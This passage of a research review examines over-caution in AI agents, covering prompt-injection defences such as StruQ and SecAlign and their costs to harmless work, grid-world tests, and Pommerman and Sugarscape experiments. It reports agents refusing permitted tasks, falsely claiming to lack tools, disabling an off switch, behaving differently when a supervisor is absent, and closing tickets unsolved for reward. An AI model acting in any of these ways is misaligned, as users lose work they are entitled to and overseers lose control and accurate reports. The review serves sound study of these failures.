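| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 12.7 | 6.7 |
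| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 6.7 |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably six runs per model and version. Chance could just barely explain a fall from six successes to two in a single model, but three models had exactly this fall. GPT-4o-mini often failed even when the way was clear, so its result is poor evidence of caution.

Masumori and Ikegami had not trained the models to be careful or told them to stay alive. They attribute the behaviour to survival reasoning in the human writing that the models learned from. But the prompt contained a plain warning of death and left unclear whether dying on the way was acceptable, so the models may simply have been interpreting an ambiguous instruction.

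Most of these models walked north every time when the way was clear, so the avoidance was selective. The agents that went on despite the poison made only about half as much progress as on the safe route, perhaps because the poison killed them on the way. If so, the agents that stayed back could not have reached the treasure anyway.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and the results may not hold for current ones.

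### Rules written from warnings

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five of the small grid-world games that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. The agent could see its reward but not a second score that also counted harm. After each attempt, it learned only whether each step had been dangerous, which is one bit per step. After every three attempts, it wrote itself a new set of rules, which was all it carried into the next round.

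In one game, a box blocks the only way to the goal. Pushing it from the north leaves it permanently in a corner, while pushing it from the west moves it harmlessly aside. The agent wrote a rule that treats entering the box's cell as dangerous from the north and safe from the west. A ban on touching boxes would have left the agent unable to reach the goal.

In three other games, the agent was right to ban a type of cell altogether, because it never needs to enter one. In one game, the cell was a button that disables the agent's off switch. In another, it was a tile that always lowers the hidden score but lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. In the third, it held an item that is worth 5 points but makes 90 per cent of the agent's later moves random.

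| Danger | Risky route: visible reward | Risky route: hidden score | Safe route: both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the box into a corner | 45 | 35 | 43 |
| Disabling the off switch | 38 | 38 | 42 |
| Stepping on the tile, supervisor absent | 47 | 17 | 41 |
| Taking the item | about 1 | about −4 | 44 |

The rules therefore reduced visible reward only a little, and in two of these games they raised it. The largest drop came in a text version of another game, where the agent handled ten support tickets. Closing them all unsolved earned 30 visible points, while solving them earned only 10. With the rules, the hidden score rose from −10 to 10. The rules did not always work. On the tile game, Claude's median hidden score over three runs was only 25, while Gemini reached 41 in all three.

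Some rules became broader over time. One rule added after the item game was to widen the avoided area whenever there was a warning. This did no harm on an open board, but in a corridor it could block the only way through.

Gallego also added false alarms. In the box game, the hidden score fell from 43 to 35 when at least a tenth of the harmless steps set off a warning. In the tile game, it fell from 41 to 17 when at least a fifth did. These lower figures are exactly the scores of the risky routes, so the agent had probably become less careful, although false alarms might be expected to make it avoid everything. With so many warnings, it could no longer pick out the real one.

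As one remedy, the agent wrote itself a rule to treat an action as dangerous only after warnings in at least two attempts. If a harmless step occurs in all three attempts and has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the rule wrongly labels it dangerous about 3 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent false-alarm rate, the rule mislabels half of such steps.

These games are easier than Pommerman in that the warning marks the dangerous step itself, whereas a Pommerman agent dies ten steps after laying the bomb. The agent also needs a good description of how the game works. Gallego found that agents given minimal prompts could not think of other routes and the warnings were useless to them.

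### Language models that write Pommerman programs

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Pommerman less directly, by having them write programs that play in a tournament. Each model then reads the game records and its rivals' code before writing a better version. Pommerman was one of three advanced additions to the main set of tasks. Most agents scored low on these additions at first, and their results rose and fell from round to round.

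A Pommerman program can score badly by standing still, wandering about without laying bombs or blowing itself up, and none of these is necessarily caused by caution. A program with a faulty search for escape routes may classify every bomb as unsafe and never lay one. This looks like class-level avoidance, but the cause is a bug. Programs in this tournament could also fail more completely, as in chess and bridge, where the agent built on DeepSeek wrote no valid code and scored zero.

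The code can show whether a program doesn't use bombs because the model that wrote it was cautious or because it made a mistake. Caution would be a good explanation if the model had a working bomb routine and deleted it after reading about self-kills in the game records. If the routine is still there but a bug stops it from running, the cause is just poor programming.

### Training against malicious instructions

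Safety training can also make language models over-cautious. An agent that reads emails, files or web pages may come across text written by an attacker, such as an order to delete the user's files. Developers use examples of harmless and malicious text to train models to resist this attack, called *prompt injection*.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) measured how this training affects ordinary work. They gave agents 97 harmless tasks in office software, banking, travel and messaging. The baseline agents were two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The defended versions used StruQ, which marks instructions and outside data with separate tags, or SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones. Each agent had ten steps, and every task it did not complete ended in a timeout.

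| Model | Valid first step | Refused | Malformed output | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, no defence | 97.9% | 0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
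| Mistral, SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 1.0% |

The StruQ and SecAlign models failed at the first step on 46 to 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for the baselines. They had read only their instructions and the task at that point, so no suspicious document can have caused the failure. In one example, the Llama model with SecAlign was asked to find a quarterly report in a folder. It replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed a tool for doing so.

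Only the SecAlign failures look like caution. StruQ's failures were mostly garbled commands. The Llama model with StruQ failed at the first step on 75 tasks but timed out on only 19, so it recovered from most of these failures. The Llama model with SecAlign refused 46 tasks at first and timed out on 35, so it must have recovered from at least 11 refusals.

With SecAlign, timeouts rose from 13 to 36 per cent for Llama and from 50 to 99 per cent for Mistral. The paper's headline comparison of 13 with 99 per cent combines Llama's baseline with Mistral's SecAlign result. Mistral with SecAlign began 52 tasks with a valid step but completed only one, so most of its failures came after the first step. In a banking task, it read the account balance and then took no action in the remaining nine steps.

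Those later failures are harder to interpret because the agents were reading unusually suspicious text, even though the tasks were harmless. Li and Zhao had added attack-like phrases to 30 per cent of the tool results, so after three results an agent had a 66 per cent chance of having seen at least one such phrase.

Meta's own version of SecAlign lost almost nothing, which suggests that training against injection does not have to ruin an agent. However, Meta's version used a slightly newer model, and Li and Zhao give no undefended result for that model on these tasks.

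### How a surface cue stops the work

Li and Zhao attribute the refusals to *shortcut learning*. A model learning to separate attacks from harmless text can do well in training by relying on words common in attacks, such as "ignore", "override" or "bypass".

Suppose one of these words occurs in 90 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of harmless texts. If training uses equal numbers of each, about 95 per cent of the training texts with the word are attacks. If only one text in a thousand is an attack in everyday use, the figure falls to under 2 per cent, so a model that still refuses every text with the word is wrong in more than 98 per cent of those refusals.

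The preferred replies can also teach the model to refuse the whole task. In an example of SecAlign's training data, the user asks for the contents of a file that includes an order to delete everything. The preferred reply declines and warns about the file, while the rejected reply carries out the deletion. The best answer, listing the contents and ignoring the order, isn't among the choices. If many examples look like this, the training data favors refusing over using a tool. The model may then become less likely to use tools in general, much as the game-playing networks in the previous sections applied a correction from one position to others. Li and Zhao did not examine the inside of their models, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

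Li and Zhao tested the cues on 61 harmless pieces of technical writing. The Llama model with SecAlign refused 1 of the 30 that used a suspicious word in an ordinary context, but 14 of the 31 that also dealt with security. For example, it accepted advice on overriding a timeout setting but refused advice on bypassing a certificate check in a test environment. The version with StruQ refused about 70 per cent of each group. SecAlign's refusals were therefore selective, but they depended on the topic of the text, not on any threat in it. Li and Zhao chose these texts because they caused trouble, so the refusal rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see.

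Retrying doesn't help much when the cue that prompted the refusal is still there. The software treats a refusal as an error and asks the agent to try another way, but the agent faces nearly the same text each time, so ten refusals in a row are common. If each attempt had an independent 47 per cent chance of refusal, such a run would occur in fewer than one in a thousand tasks.

Earlier refusals may add to the problem. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models saw a history of refusals before an ordinary task. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 14.8 per cent of the tasks, up from zero. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed below 1 per cent throughout. In a susceptible model, this resembles the hot stove effect, because each refusal makes the next more likely and produces no evidence that the tool would have worked.

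Even rare refusals add up over a long task. Li and Zhao note that developers usually test defences on single replies and accept a wrongful refusal rate of up to 5 per cent. If a task has ten necessary steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of a refusal that ends the task, the agent finishes about 60 per cent of the time.

### Small and large models on harmless tasks

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared refusals across models with no special defence against injection, using 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. The agents had simulated tools such as web search and a command line, and either chose their own tools or received the right tool for each step.

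| Model | Own tools: harmless refused | Own tools: harmful refused | Tools supplied: harmless refused | Tools supplied: harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 77.9% | 18.3% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 10.0% | 76.0% | 35.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7% | 39.5% | 5.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 57.9% | 18.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 74.4% | 0% | 93.9% |
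| Qwen3-32B | 19.0% | 16.0% | 8.3% | 40.0% |

The smaller model in each family refused more harmless tasks than the larger one. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models learn to refuse whatever looks risky. The size of the gap depends on the test. With tools supplied, GPT-5-Mini refused 21 of the 60 harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 11, but when the agents chose their own tools, the difference was one task.

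Safety does not require agents to refuse harmless tasks. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused none of the harmless tasks and about as many of the harmful ones as the two GPT-5 models did.

Qwen3-32B, unusually, refused harmless tasks slightly more often than harmful ones when it chose its own tools. When given the tools, it refused far more harmful tasks and fewer harmless ones. Many of the refusals counted in the first setting were therefore probably failures to plan the task. Ma and colleagues point out the same problem with long tasks, on which some agents seemed safer only because they could not do the work.

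The reasons a model gives can help separate the two. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals by whether the model cited harm, missing tools or both. But a stated reason may be false, as when the SecAlign model claimed that it could not open files.

### Ignoring good advice in New York

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) studied caution towards other agents. In a simplified New York, 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 "Red" agents tried to talk them into going past billboards. The Blue agents did not know which agents were Red. Both sides started from the small model Qwen3-4B, and the researchers retrained them after each round on examples of good and bad behaviour.

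| Blue agents | Untrained | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow helpful advice | 88.2% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Did not follow harmful advice | 93.5% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| Reached the destination | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Passed a billboard | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Reached it without passing a billboard | 17.3% | 24.0% | 18.0% |

The untrained agents ignored nearly all advice, good or bad, yet three quarters of them still passed a billboard, so their general distrust did little to keep them safe. Training made them only slightly more selective. The measure also overstates their fault, because an agent that ignores a helpful suggestion may know an equally good route.

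Sinha and colleagues see a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, since round 8 produced the safest policy and round 10 the most successful one. If reaching the destination is worth 1 point, the round 8 policy is better only if the penalty for passing a billboard is more than about 2.4 points.

The evidence for a general trade-off is weak. Rounds 8 and 10 differ by only 8 billboard visitors out of 150, which could easily be chance. Across all ten policies in the paper, the correlation between reaching the destination and passing a billboard is about −0.1, so the more successful policies were not less safe. Round 8 was also better than round 10 at getting agents to their destinations without passing a billboard.

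### Too careful with files, too bold with answers

Leading models still wrongly refused useful steps in 2026. In April, while preparing the research benchmark *1GC-7RC* (2026), its designers found that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted code that needed a malware check. It then refused to edit them and could make no progress. The designers added a paragraph to every agent's prompt explaining that the files belonged to the agent. They do not report how often the problem occurred.

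Chat tests could easily miss a fault like this. *AgentBoundary* (2026) points out that the usual over-refusal benchmarks examine only the model's reply, so they cannot show whether an agent used a tool it was allowed to use.

Newer models can also show too little caution. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), agents received questions whose answers were not in the available documents. When the search tool refused to return results, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted 84 per cent of the time that they had no answer, up from 24 per cent with an ordinary search tool. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the figure rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent, though a direct instruction in the prompt raised it to 17 per cent. These two models needed more caution about what they knew, which differs from caution about using tools.

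### How far the comparison with game agents holds

Game agents and language-model agents can both fail because they do not tell safe situations from dangerous ones. A SecAlign model that refuses a harmless guide because it mentions certificates is much like the agent in the earlier worked example, which never acted because it saw only the average risk. Each needs better information about the situation, or training examples in which the same action is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

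A Pommerman network gives up bombs only after blowing itself up many times, but the language-model agents that stopped short of the poison had never touched any. They held back because of what they had read, so their caution is not a hot stove effect, and a lucky early experience in the game could not have prevented it.

Instructions can also change how a language model behaves. The remedy for Opus 4.7 was a paragraph in the prompt, whereas a network that has stopped using bombs needs more training. In another Sugarscape test, two agents were running out of energy and could kill each other for more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of runs, but in only 16.7 per cent when Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its runs with or without that sentence. Instructions can also fail after safety training. The SecAlign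 model, for example, replied that it did not have the tools listed in its prompt.

The biggest difference is who suffers the harm. A Pommerman agent that kills itself usually hurts its own chances of winning, but when an office agent deletes the wrong file or needlessly refuses to act, the user suffers. If trainers penalise harmful actions but do not reward finished work, the agent's best policy is to refuse everything, and nothing in the task itself corrects this.

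In a later paper, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), Li and Zhao argue that refusal is the wrong tool for this problem because it blocks an action entirely when limiting its scope would be enough. An agent asked to tidy one folder should be able to delete files there but nowhere else. They propose a separate program that compares each action with the permissions the user has granted, then allows it, narrows it or asks a person. This resembles Pommerman's action filter, which let the agent lay a bomb whenever it could still escape.

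The paper makes an argument but does not test such a program. It also does not settle how to write the permissions for an open-ended task, which is the hardest part. If the permissions are too narrow, the program will block useful work just as an over-cautious model does.
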